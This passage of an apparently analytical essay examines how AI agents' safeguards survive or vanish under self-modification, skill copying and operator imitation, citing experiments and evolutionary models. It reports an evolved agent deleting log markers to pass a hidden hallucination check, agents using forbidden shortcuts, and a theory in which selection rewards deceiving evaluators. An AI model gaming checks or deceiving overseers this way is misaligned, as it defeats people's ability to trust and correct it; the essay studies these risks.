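| Workflow | 20 rounds of optimisation on programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-72B | Refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code | Refused 5.6% |
| Memory | Three rounds of drawing lessons from bug fixes, with Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refused 99.4% of the same kind of request | Refused 54.4% |
| Tools | Eight models each built tools for 25 harmless tasks, then faced similar but riskier tasks | Not measured | Acted unsafely in 65.5% of the riskier tasks |

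The tools experiment has no baseline, so it can't show a decline. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* provides one in a follow-up with newer models. None of these models acted unsafely before the agents began building and reusing tools, but 24% to 56% of cases were unsafe afterwards.

The follow-up also gave eleven models records of past actions that had earned good feedback. In customer service, for example, an agent might learn that refunds please customers and then offer refunds to people who had not asked for them. Ten of the models acted unsafely in at least 90% of the customer service cases, up from 10% or less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never acted unsafely in customer service or the three other fields tested, so a model's weights can keep an agent from acting on bad lessons in its memory.

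Warnings helped unevenly. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. In the follow-up, a security reminder reduced the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro adopted malicious code from the internet from 95% to 3%, but Kimi K2's rate fell only from 88% to 87%.

Safety did not decline in one experiment, in which OpenClaw agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, the social network for agents, and could rewrite their own SOUL.md files. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. Fewer attacks succeeded against each model, although for two of them the difference was a single attack. Posts about safety made up 34 of the 100 most popular on Moltbook, which may explain the improvement. Self-modification can evidently make an agent safer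 if it learns from the right material, but the experiment tested only changes to text, so it provides little evidence about changes to code.

### Why safeguards disappear or stay

The workflow experiment is a clear example of accidental loss. The optimised workflow made three attempts at each task and had a model choose among them. This is sensible for programming, but when the request was harmful, the model tended to choose a detailed answer over a safer one. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the model never chose a refusal when another answer was available, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals, or 4.8% of the time. The measured rate was 5.6%. Attempts by one model are unlikely to be fully independent, so the close match may be partly luck, but the experiment shows how a harmless-looking step can remove most refusals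 without anyone deleting a safeguard.

Accidents of this kind are hard to notice. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the first ten tasks expose an agent that can no longer edit code, but programming tasks would not reveal a broken approval step or a log that has stopped recording.

Selection can also remove a safeguard because agents score higher without it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found an example when they used their system to stop the model from making up tool results instead of running the tool. The scaffold put special markers in the log whenever a tool ran, and a hidden check looked for those markers in the model's own text, a sign that it was imitating tool use. One new agent's code no longer logged the markers, although the instructions had forbidden changing them. It received a perfect score of 2.0 without fixing the fault, while an agent that had partly fixed it scored 1.67. The edit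 looked like a tidier log format, and it would raise the score whether or not the model meant to defeat the check, which the edit alone doesn't reveal.

Other safeguards stay because they help with the task. The scaffold that evolved on Terminal-Bench gained seven skills, all about checking work. They include instructions to establish what an acceptable result looks like, inspect the actual output and rely on real tool results. An agent that checks its work fails fewer tests, so selection keeps the habit even if nobody values it for safety.

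WebArena-Infinity shows that an agent's written rules can be a poor guide to its conduct. The starting prompt told the agent to use only an application's visible interface, but an audit found that 293 of its runs used forbidden shortcuts, such as reading the application's source files on the host computer. Evolution replaced the strict rule with limited permission to use the application's own internal functions, along with instructions to verify the result. The number of runs with forbidden shortcuts fell to 17, although a comparison of the two prompts alone would have suggested that the agent had become less safe. Zhang, Dai and colleagues caution that filters already in place may also have contributed to the drop.

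Restoring a lost safeguard and letting evolution continue would help show why it disappeared. If the safeguard lowered the score, selection should remove it again, but if an unrelated edit broke it, it should last until another edit happens to break it.

### Where a safeguard in code lasts

Safeguards in a scaffold's code should therefore spread intact when people copy the scaffold unchanged, but disappear easily once a model starts editing it. They should last through many rounds of editing only if the test rewards them or the evolving part of the agent cannot change them. The prediction would be wrong if untested, editable safeguards that lower the score survived long runs as often as tested ones.

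Adding a safety test to the benchmark may not be enough. Suppose a child solves every programming task its parent solved and three more, but fails a safety test that its parent passed. If the safety test counts as one more task, g is 2 and R is 1, so a tolerance of 1 would make the child eligible. A separate safety score with no tolerance for losses would rule it out. Zhang, Dai and colleagues similarly suggest that their retests could specify what a deployed agent must never lose.

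A safeguard outside the agent's code can still fail if it depends on something the agent controls. Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Their hidden check was already separate from the agent's code, but it depended on markers that the agent could delete. An approval step has the same weakness if the agent's code controls when approval is requested. The approval step is safer on the server that carries out the action, where the action fails without approval.

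People are still the selectors in *DarwinX*, which describes its process as literal natural selection because nobody picks the winners by hand. They chose the benchmarks and the promotion rule, so they are selecting even where an AI judge does the scoring. Researchers who want to keep a safeguard can therefore change the test. They would lose some of that control if agents could also rewrite the code that selects parents, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues list as a direction for future work.

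## The operator's configuration as the inherited unit

Researchers who evolve scaffolds usually hold the model fixed, but operators outside the laboratory have less reason to separate the parts of a configuration. If a colleague's agent clears a support queue overnight, the surest way for an operator to get the same result is to copy its model, prompt, skills and permission settings together. The inherited unit is then the whole configuration.

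### Parts that travel together

Much of an OpenClaw configuration sits in a few files. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, one file names the default model and the workspace, which holds the identity files. Skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them, have their own folders. Copying these files and folders transfers the choice of model, the persona and the working rules together, but normally not passwords, accounts or money.

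Copying only one part of a configuration produces a different agent. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran a default OpenClaw agent on Moltbook for a week alongside twelve others, each of which differed from it in the persona file, the model or the operating rules. Average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words across persona files with the same model, and from 92 to 216 words across models with the default files. The experiment had one agent per setting and measured style, not safety, but the same reasoning applies to safeguards. For example, an operator may allow a bold persona because the agent's account can only read files, but someone who copies only the persona does not copy that restriction.

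Configurations also differ from copied text or code in that a person normally copies them, so what spreads depends on what operators want. But *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's sharing site, lets agents find and add further skills themselves.

### Templates and defaults

Few operators need to start from nothing. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that AWS and DigitalOcean offer one-click installations that combine Ollama with a web interface. Public repositories supply smaller parts of a configuration, such as skill files. *Who Delegates to AI* (2026) draws on about 3.8 million of these from GitHub. According to *@skills* (2026), the main registry, skills.sh, ranks skills by number of installations and lets users install each one with a single command. This ranking favours skills that are already popular, whether or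 not they are safe.

*From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) matched skills in GitHub projects with skills in this registry and found 3,709 likely copies, 70.3% of them nearly word for word. Among copies of software-engineering skills, 53% never changed after adoption, and two fifths of those missed at least one later revision of the original. Instructions about dealing with the user were among those that changed least, with edits in only 1.6% of the altered copies that the researchers examined. These instructions include asking for confirmation before deleting a branch of code, so a safeguard in the original skill can reach most later users, but few of them will add one that its author forgot.

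Defaults spread in the same way. Ollama has no built-in authentication. A normal installation accepts requests only from its own machine, but the standard command for its official Docker package opens it to outside networks. An operator who runs that command without a firewall copies the exposure along with the software. Xu and colleagues scanned the internet daily for a year and found exposed Ollama servers at 152,137 addresses. An earlier survey of 15 such programs, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), found 320,102 public services and also pointed to insecure defaults.

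These operators seldom changed what they had installed. For five security flaws, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with outdated software had upgraded by the end of the study. Yet the share of servers with software old enough to have one of the flaws fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, because old installations disappeared and new ones ran newer versions. A safer default therefore spreads mainly through new installations. The figures exaggerate neglect somewhat, since an operator who moved to a new address or closed the server to outsiders would count as having disappeared.

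Operators change defaults that get in their way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission before running most commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of its active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the permission requests with an automated check that blocks risky commands. Users who had never chosen a setting moved to the new default automatically, while those who had set their own kept it.

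Claude Code runs on closed models, but operators of open-weight models are probably impatient with permission requests too. The settings and the Ollama figures suggest that operators keep a safe default if it rarely interrupts them. If a template includes an approval step that appears fifty times a day, many operators will inherit the step and then remove it.

### Imitating a better-paid operator

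Operators also copy one another, and the Fermi rule is a standard way to model this. An operator i picks a random peer j, compares payoffs, and adopts the peer's setup with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (πⱼ − πᵢ)))

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are the two payoffs, and β, the selection strength, sets how much the difference between them affects the operator's decision to copy. At β = 0, the operator copies a peer half the time, regardless of payoffs. At a very high β, the operator almost always copies a peer with a higher payoff and almost never copies one with a lower payoff.

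If β = 1 and a setup with safeguards earns 4 while one without earns 5, an operator with safeguards copies one without with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, and the reverse happens with probability 0.27. As *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) points out, people who follow this rule sometimes switch to a strictly worse strategy. If a penalty of 2 lowers the payoff without safeguards to 3, the two probabilities swap.

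Small differences accumulate over repeated rounds. If half the operators start with safeguards and there is no penalty, the expected share with safeguards falls to 38% after one round and about 7% after five. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that the rule also gives simple formulas, at any selection strength, for the chance that a newcomer takes over. If operators update one at a time, a single operator without safeguards in a large population has a 63% chance of eventually converting everyone when there is no penalty, and practically no chance with the penalty.

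### A simulation of 512 users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the Fermi rule to 512 simulated users of AI assistants. Each user chose a model and a general direction for the assistant, either Collective (put the group's welfare first) or Selfish (put its own first). The three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, are all closed, so the results bear on how operators imitate one another and not on any open model.

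The motivating example is an online service that slows down for everyone if too many assistants use it heavily. Three games represent conflicts of this kind:

- **Public goods.** Each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players.
- **Collective risk.** Each player keeps one unit or gives it up to prevent a disaster. If at least half give theirs up, everyone receives two units.
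- **Common pool.** Players harvest a shared stock, either with restraint or intensively. Heavy harvesting leaves less to regrow and can destroy the stock.

Each model first wrote 512 strategies per game for each attitude, describing each one in words and then translating it into code. In every generation, users played four games of 20 rounds in random groups of 4 in one experiment and 64 in another. Each user then compared their payoffs with a random peer's. Willis and colleagues set β to 1 and scaled payoffs from 0 to 1, so the probability of copying always lay between 0.27 and 0.73. A user who copied a peer took the peer's model and attitude but drew a new strategy from the matching set. The model or attitude changed at random 0.25% of the time.

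The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, from 100 runs per column. Welfare is 0% for the lowest total payoff the group could get and 100% for the highest.

| Users' choice | Public goods, groups of 4 | Collective risk, groups of 4 | Common pool, groups of 4 | Public goods, groups of 64 | Collective risk, groups of 64 | Common pool, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
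| Claude, Collective | 13% | 6% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Claude, Selfish | 24% | 31% | 1% | 8% | 5% | 38% |
| Gemini, Collective | 17% | 4% | 43% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Gemini, Selfish | 27% | 13% | 41% | 16% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT, Collective | 9% | 9% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| GPT, Selfish | 9% | 38% | 2% | 65% | 80% | 29% |
| All Collective users | 40% | 18% | 56% | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare | 65% | 57% | 91% | 4% | 23% | 15% |

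In groups of 64, Selfish users took over in every game and welfare collapsed. Groups of 4 did much better, especially in the common pool game. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of Collective users, who then earn enough for others to imitate them. If half the population is Collective, one in 16 groups of 4 is all Collective, but almost no groups of 64 are. In the public goods game, contributors also lose more in large groups, because they get back only about 3% of each unit in a group of 64, compared with half in a group of 4.

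The success of an attitude depended heavily on the model. Selfish users of GPT made up 80% of the population in the collective risk game with large groups, but only 2% in the common pool game with small ones. In that second game, Selfish users of Gemini did nearly as well as Collective ones. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, Selfish Gemini users reached 87% and welfare rose to 94%, although only 12% of users were Collective. Gemini's Selfish strategies kept welfare high when groups were small, but someone who counted only the users' instructions would have predicted very low welfare. This is a good reason to treat model and instruction as one unit here.

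Stronger selection made large groups worse. In groups of 64, the Collective share ranged from 23% to 36% at β = 0.25, and from 3% to 6% at β = 4. Letting users play 16 games per generation instead of 4 made little difference.

Willis and colleagues present the results as the outcome that imitation leads to, without predicting when real users would reach it. The users they model have no brand loyalty or switching costs, and can see roughly how well their peers are doing. Selfish play in these games also differs from unsafe conduct. The results apply best to safeguards that burden the operator and mainly protect other people, such as a limit on how heavily an agent uses a shared service.

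### Making safeguards pay

If operators copy whole configurations from peers who do well, how safe agents are should depend on operators' incentives. Liability, insurance, platform rules and safe defaults could then change which agents spread without any change to the models. This is deduced from the imitation rule, and there is little evidence for it. Willis and colleagues suggest reputation systems, limits on agents' actions and default prompts that encode collective welfare as possible remedies, but they did not test them.

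Under this rule, a rare, heavy liability penalty can fail where a regular one of the same average size succeeds. The table uses the earlier payoffs of 4 with safeguards and 5 without, and assumes operators look only at the latest round.

| Penalty for lacking safeguards | Average payoff without safeguards | Chance that a safeguarded operator copies an unsafeguarded one | Chance of the reverse | Safeguarded share after five rounds, from 50% |
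|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 7% |
| 2 in every round | 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 93% |
| 20 in one round out of ten | 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 16% |

In the last row, nine out of ten unsafeguarded operators look successful at any given moment, and their peers copy them. The tenth loses heavily, but a loss of 20 deters imitators barely more than a loss of 5. Insurance could correct this by replacing the occasional cost of a lawsuit with a regular premium, but only if insurers could verify safeguards and charge operators less for having them. A flat premium would lower the payoffs of safeguarded and unsafeguarded operators equally, leaving the probabilities of copying unchanged.

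Platform rules act faster because they don't depend on a lawsuit. A cloud company could refuse to run model servers that lack authentication, which would remove any advantage of an exposed setup on its machines. Ten providers accounted for 46.69% of Xu and colleagues' observations, so rules at those companies could cover nearly half of the exposed servers. Operators who object could move to another provider, and the rules would not affect those running models at home.

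Defaults also matter because imitation can't introduce a strategy that nobody in the population uses, as the review *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out. Even a large reward for safeguards won't spread them through imitation alone if no successful operator has them. Templates can supply those first examples, and incentives can then determine whether safeguards spread.

None of this affects operators who hide from courts, insurers and reputable hosts. A fraudster's payoff from an unrestricted agent stays at 5 under any law, unless someone finds the fraudster. A fair test would therefore compare ordinary businesses that use the same open model under different liability rules. If they kept safeguards equally often under each set of rules, operators' incentives would matter less than the imitation rule implies.

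### Whether a remixed bundle is still a unit

A sceptic could object that operators change something at every copy, so nothing stable is inherited. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this objection. It compared 137,470 skills and found that 66.8% closely resembled at least one other, usually by a different author, but only 14.6% were exact duplicates. Among skills grouped into families by name, 97% of pairs differed in some way.

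This need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that most copies are nearly verbatim, because the two studies use different measures. Zhu and colleagues count a pair as modified if a single character differs, and one of their examples is a file of 17,056 characters in which one line changed. They compare copies with one another as well as with originals, and they caution that similarity does not prove descent. Gao and colleagues' measure errs in the other direction, by overlooking larger changes. In a skill of typical length, someone could delete about 30 tokens, enough for a short safety rule, and the copy would still count as nearly verbatim.

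The objection is stronger for whole configurations than for single skills. Suppose a configuration has five parts, and each survives copying unchanged 70% of the time, independently of the others. Only 17% of copies would match the original in every part, and fewer than 1% would after three rounds of copying. An exact configuration is therefore a poor candidate for a long-lived replicator.

Lewontin's standard, however, requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. The simulated users met this standard even though they copied only the model and attitude that had produced a peer's strategy, not the strategy itself. Selection still transformed the population within 2,000 generations. Real operators probably also keep some parts together because they suit each other, such as a prompt and a model.

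The less faithfully operators copy configurations, the larger an incentive must be to keep a safeguard in circulation. In Gao and colleagues' data, about a quarter of reused skills were changed when they were added, and 31% of the altered copies they examined had edits to the rules for the agent's conduct. That is roughly 8% of all copies, and some of those edits made the rules stricter. If 8% of copies lost a safeguard, configurations with it would have to be copied about 9% more often than those without it for the safeguard to persist. If 30% lost it, they would have to be copied 43% more often.

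## How the choice of unit changes predictions about safety

Researchers can measure a loss of 8% or 30% per copy only once they know which part of an agent carries the safeguard. An operator who copies a cautious agent and gets a reckless one may have left out a prompt, a permission or the model itself. To find out which, researchers can swap one part, hold the others fixed and measure how closely the new agent's behavior matches the old one's.

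### Swapping one part at a time

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same text, which contained a persona that described rules as non-negotiable and a memory of three occasions when the agent had resisted pressure to cut corners. Each agent made multiple-choice decisions in 12 regulated fields, and a follow-up message then challenged its answer. A separate model judged whether the agent's final choice complied with the rules. Agents without the persona and memory still received the rules for each task.

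| Model | Complied without the persona and memory | Complied with them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% |

The text made a clear difference only on Gemma, where it turned the least compliant of the three models into the most compliant. With the text in place, switching from Gemma to GLM lowered compliance by 3.3 percentage points, and switching to DeepSeek lowered it by 2.5. GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points, about as much as two runs of the same agent did. Compliance did not change significantly when an extra instruction told the agent that its model had changed but its values had not.

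Asking the agents about their values would not have revealed any of this. Before each decision, Kang and colleagues asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and every model professed strong commitment to the rules in every run. A swap test therefore has to measure agents' behavior.

Text can matter much more when the model stays the same. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a society of fifty agents on one Qwen model and swapped text between twenty pairs. Giving an agent another's persona moved its behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and giving it the donor's accumulated memory moved it slightly further. The two figures total more than 100%, which suggests that persona and memory carry some of the same information. Some overlap is expected, since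 each agent wrote its memory while acting under its persona. The experiment measured behaviour in general, not safety.

Scaffolds have a small average effect on safety, but that average hides large differences between scaffolds and between models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. Two scaffolds changed the overall safety score by less than one point. The third, which splits each question into smaller ones for separate calls to the model and then combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse but Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Part of this scaffold's effect comes from the test format, because the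 scaffold dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the smaller questions.

Agents under attack show a similar pattern. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that attack success rates ranged from 40% to 75% across five models on OpenClaw, and from 40% to 48.6% across three scaffolds with one model. The choice of model mattered more in this comparison, but it is unknown whether the other four models would have responded to the scaffolds in the same way.

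A single swap is therefore not enough when the parts interact. A better test would try every text on every model in every scaffold. With three of each, that makes 27 agents, which a research group could test but most operators would not.

### Heritability as a slope

Geneticists measure how far offspring follow their parents with a slope. Plot each offspring's trait against its parent's, draw the best straight line, and the steepness of the line is the heritability:

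h = Cov(parent, offspring) / Var(parent)

Var is the variance, which measures how much the parents differ. If h is 1, a parent that is ten points safer than another has offspring that are ten points safer on average. If h is 0, a parent's safety doesn't help predict its offspring's safety. Quantitative geneticists usually write this quantity as h², but h is simpler here.

Kang and colleagues' results give a rough slope for an agent whose text moves to a different model. Two parents on Gemma, one with the persona and memory and one without, differ in compliance by 5.8 points. Their copies differ by 1.2 points on DeepSeek, a slope of about 0.2, and by 0.2 points in the opposite direction on GLM, a slope of practically zero. The uncertainty in the DeepSeek figure alone would allow a slope from about −0.4 to 0.8, and all the agents complied more than 90% of the time, which left little room for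 differences.

Heritability is a property of a population and a method of copying, not of a single file. Suppose that an agent's rate of safe conduct is the sum of two independent effects, one from its text with a variance of 100 and one from its model with a variance of 400. If copies keep the text but run on a random model, a regression of their rates on their parents' rates has a slope of 100/500, or 0.2. If they keep the weights but get random text, the slope is 0.8. But if everyone used the same model, the slope for text would be 1, even though the text and the method of copying it had not changed.

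The slope also limits how much selection can improve safety. If owners copy agents that are on average 10 points safer than the population, the next generation will be 2 points safer when the slope is 0.2 and 8 points safer when it is 0.8. These figures assume that copying doesn't itself lower safety. Even with a slope of 1, where offspring keep the full difference between their parents, a 10-point drop in every copy would cancel the gain from selection, and a larger drop would make the population less safe.

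### The same population under other assumptions

For a trait that an agent either has or lacks, the slope is the share of safe copies among the offspring of safe parents, minus the share among the offspring of unsafe parents. In the worked example for the Price equation, these shares were 90% and 0%, so the slope was 0.9. The safe share of the population fell from 0.60 to 0.50 in one round. Different assumptions about the inherited unit give very different results.

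Suppose first that safety comes from the weights of a popular base model. The 60 safe agents descend from it and leave 1.3 copies each, because people like the model for reasons other than safety. The other 40 agents leave 1.0 each. Fine-tuning still removes the trait from 10% of the safe agents' copies, so 70.2 of their 78 copies are safe on average. With the 40 copies from the other agents, the total is 118. The safe share barely changes, going from 0.6 to 70.2/118, or about 0.595. Selection adds 0.061 and imperfect copying subtracts 0.066.

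Now suppose that copies inherit only text, that each copy runs on a randomly chosen model, and that conduct depends entirely on that model. If 30% of the available models enforce safe conduct, the safe share becomes 0.30 in one round, whichever parents produced more copies. Selection still favours one kind of parent, but the copies' conduct doesn't depend on their parents' conduct, so the transmission term cancels the effect of selection.

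The table adds two cases. One is a safeguard in scaffold code that doesn't affect test results, and the other is a configuration that earns operators slightly more money than the alternative. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Copies per safe agent | Copies per unsafe agent | Slope | Safe share after one round | Safe share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, 10% loss | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 |
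| Popular base model, 10% loss | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.595 | 0.57 |
| Text only, 30% of models strict | Any number | Any number | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Untested safeguard in code, 30% loss | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Better-paid configuration, 8% loss | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Different remedies also work in each case. Halving the loss from fine-tuning would raise the base-model result from 0.595 to 0.63. In the text-only case, doubling the number of copies that safe parents leave would have no effect, but raising the share of strict models from 30% to 50% would immediately raise the safe share to 0.50.

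The text-only result depends heavily on copies being placed on models at random. If copies instead stay on their parent's model, the slope returns to 1, and it matters again which parents leave more copies.

### Predictions for each unit and selector

The next table combines the four units with the two kinds of selector. "Self-copying agents" means agents whose copies nobody chooses among.

| Inherited unit | Selector | Prediction | Intervention that would matter |
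|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | People | Safety spreads with popular base models and erodes as people fine-tune them | Safer training of the next popular base model |
| Weights | Self-copying agents | Exact copies keep their dispositions, and the most willing copiers crowd out the rest | Fewer vulnerable machines and faster removal |
| Text | People | Rules spread among owners who value them but work only on models that follow them | Safe templates, and rules that hosts add to every prompt |
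| Text | Self-copying agents | Text collects on permissive models and loses its rules against copying | Checks by model providers and hosting companies |
| Scaffold | People | Safeguards last through editing if tests reward them | A separate safety test with no tolerance for losses |
| Scaffold | Self-copying agents | Checks that slow copying disappear from code that agents can edit | Approval steps on servers that agents don't control |
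| Operator's configuration | People | Safeguards follow operators' payoffs | Regular penalties, risk-based insurance and safe defaults |
| Operator's configuration | Self-copying agents | Complete copies are rare, because accounts and money don't copy | Identity checks on new accounts and payments |

The predictions about people have better support than those about self-copying agents. Researchers have observed people downloading models, reusing skills and keeping default settings, but no one has observed rival lineages of agents competing outside experiments, so the predictions about those agents are mostly deductions.

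A remedy aimed at the wrong unit could fail completely. Insurance premiums have no effect on a lineage without an operator to pay them, and making one base model more careful does little to control text that can move to a less careful one. Permissions on outside servers depend less on the choice of unit, because an agent without access to a payment system can't use it, whatever the agent inherited.

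A real agent may belong in several rows. The agents in Palisade's longest chain passed on weights, scaffold and prompt, so a model's tendency to avoid copying and the instruction to continue could both affect the next generation. The swap test can show which matters more in such cases.

### When AIs design their successors

Harris's theory of self-designing AI covers a case between the table's two selectors. AIs design their own descendants, but people decide how much computing power each design's descendants get. Although people no longer make the variants, they are still the selectors by the test of whose wishes affect which variants become common.

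Harris represents all possible programs as an endless branching tree. Each program designs various successors with fixed probabilities that people can't alter, and its fitness is the computing power people allocate to it. A lineage in this model never returns to an earlier design, whereas a biological mutation can reverse an earlier one.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s grows, where Z(s) is the size of a program's lineage after s generations. This is the geometric mean of the lineage's growth factors per generation over the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's lineage has grown to 3 units and B's to 512.

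A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. Harris illustrates the consequence with a tree in which every program has two possible successors, one slightly fitter and one slightly less fit, and the steps halve in size each generation. A single step down permanently lowers the best fitness a lineage can approach, so every lineage except the one that improves at every step eventually shrinks to a negligible share.

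Fitness may not rise even when selection favours it. If each program designs only one successor and that successor is always slightly worse, fitness keeps falling because there are no competing variants to select from. A fitter design can also lose to a less fit one if fewer of its successors work. Suppose one design has a fitness of 2.0 but only 40% of its successors work, and another has a fitness of 1.5 and 90% of its successors work. Each generation, the first lineage shrinks to 0.8 times its size, while the second grows to 1.35 times its size. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, because a lineage on a broad, low peak in the fitness landscape can outcompete one on a tall, narrow peak.

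Harris proves that fitness does rise to its highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and makes only further copies of itself. For example, suppose fitness in a line of programs halves each generation, starting at 2, and 10% of each program's offspring are locked. Locked copies of the first program keep its fitness of 2 while the unlocked line deteriorates, so they grow from 10% of the population after one generation to 45% after three and 93% after five.

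Under a weaker condition, every program has some chance of a successor at least as fit as itself. This sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness can still rise and fall. Locking also works less well if fitness has no upper limit, because a new design can then be so successful that it vastly outnumbers all the older locked copies, even if many of its own successors are useless.

Among open-weight models, an unaltered checkpoint comes closest to a locked copy, but only its weights are locked. An agent that runs the checkpoint and can rewrite its own instructions can still behave differently from one generation to the next. Locking also preserves whatever traits made a program fit, which may or may not include safety.

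The difference between fitness and safety matters most for deception. Harris shows that if a program's fitness is the sum of a reward for being useful and a reward for deceiving its evaluators, then with locking, both rewards rise to their maximum. This holds even if deception can add only 1 unit and usefulness can add 10, because a program that is both useful and deceptive is still fitter than one that is only useful. But the proof assumes that designs can approach both maximums at once. If deceiving evaluators took effort away from useful work, the fittest design might deceive them very little.

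Harris therefore suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, but Harris acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. The agent that dropped the log markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine is one example. High average fitness also doesn't guarantee safety if a single rare program could cause a catastrophe.

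Harris lists several limits of the model. Its AIs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people and other AIs do. The tree also rules out merging, recombination and the partial reuse of earlier systems, which are all common among open-weight models. The theory also assumes people can design how computing power is allocated. One laboratory might manage that, but thousands of adopters decide separately how much computing power to give downloaded models, and agents on stolen machines take computing power that nobody allocated to them.

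Harris also uses "heritable" more strictly than Lewontin does, calling a trait heritable only if every possible descendant of a program with the trait also has it. In the original example of 100 agents, only being unsafe meets this standard, because all copies of unsafe agents are unsafe, while some copies of safe agents are too. Lewontin's looser standard suits the messy copying of open-weight agents better.

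### Whether there is a single unit

Some philosophers doubt that an AI system has one natural boundary. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates for the thing that has a mind, including the running model, a single conversation with it, and the persona it adopts. Each has difficulties; for example, the same running model behaves differently across conversations, and a jailbreak can make a new character seem to take over partway through one.

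A dispute about minds points to a similar problem, though it doesn't settle what copies inherit. Several units may operate at once, as in Lewontin's example of the mould. Pluralism about units is sensible, but each unit still needs testing. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, someone who treated the text as the only unit would be right about the agent on Gemma and wrong about the one on GLM.

In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, the engineer Eric Drexler makes a stronger objection, that developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". An animal that dies before reproducing leaves no offspring, so evolution shaped animal behaviour around survival. Training rewards an AI model for performing tasks, not for its own persistence. Many AI products also combine dozens of models that run briefly and then stop, leaving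 no lasting entity that could preserve itself.

Drexler's account of the origin of drives is persuasive. A capable model need not want to survive just because animals do. Boudry uses the same argument against fears of AI domination, but does not apply it to agents that reproduce in the wild.

The argument is weaker as an account of how open-weight agents spread. Adopters judge the whole agent, which Hull would call the interactor, but copy its parts, the replicators. Selection can therefore depend on the whole agent even though its parts are what is inherited. A tendency to refuse requests can also spread or disappear without any drive to survive, so the absence of such a drive doesn't help predict what happens to safety dispositions.

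Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how a system's motivations could affect selection even during development. A capable AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible in the long run would try to get itself deployed with a lot of influence, since that would lead to more paperclips. Selection would then favour this motivation because of what the whole system does. But a system that wanted to raise the reward number in a log file would not make that motivation more likely to be selected by tampering with the log if training used a different record. Developers adjust parameters, as Drexler says, but which parameters they keep may depend on what the whole system was trying to do.

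### Humans and AI as one unit

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have proposed a larger unit than any in the table. They argue that humans and AI could one day become a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes merged to form the first complex cells, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). They point to early signs such as AI's influence on education, careers and the choice of partners, and to people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

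In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) argues that a human and an AI form a unit only if the combination reproduces and its offspring resemble it as a combination. Dependence alone isn't enough. An AI system that everybody uses but that has no offspring could change how humans evolve without forming a new individual with them. The requirement could be met if AI systems reproduced on their own and formed lasting partnerships with people, or if societies passed AI systems from parents to children. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggested that parents could pass on AI by having the algorithms from their devices copied to devices assigned to their children.

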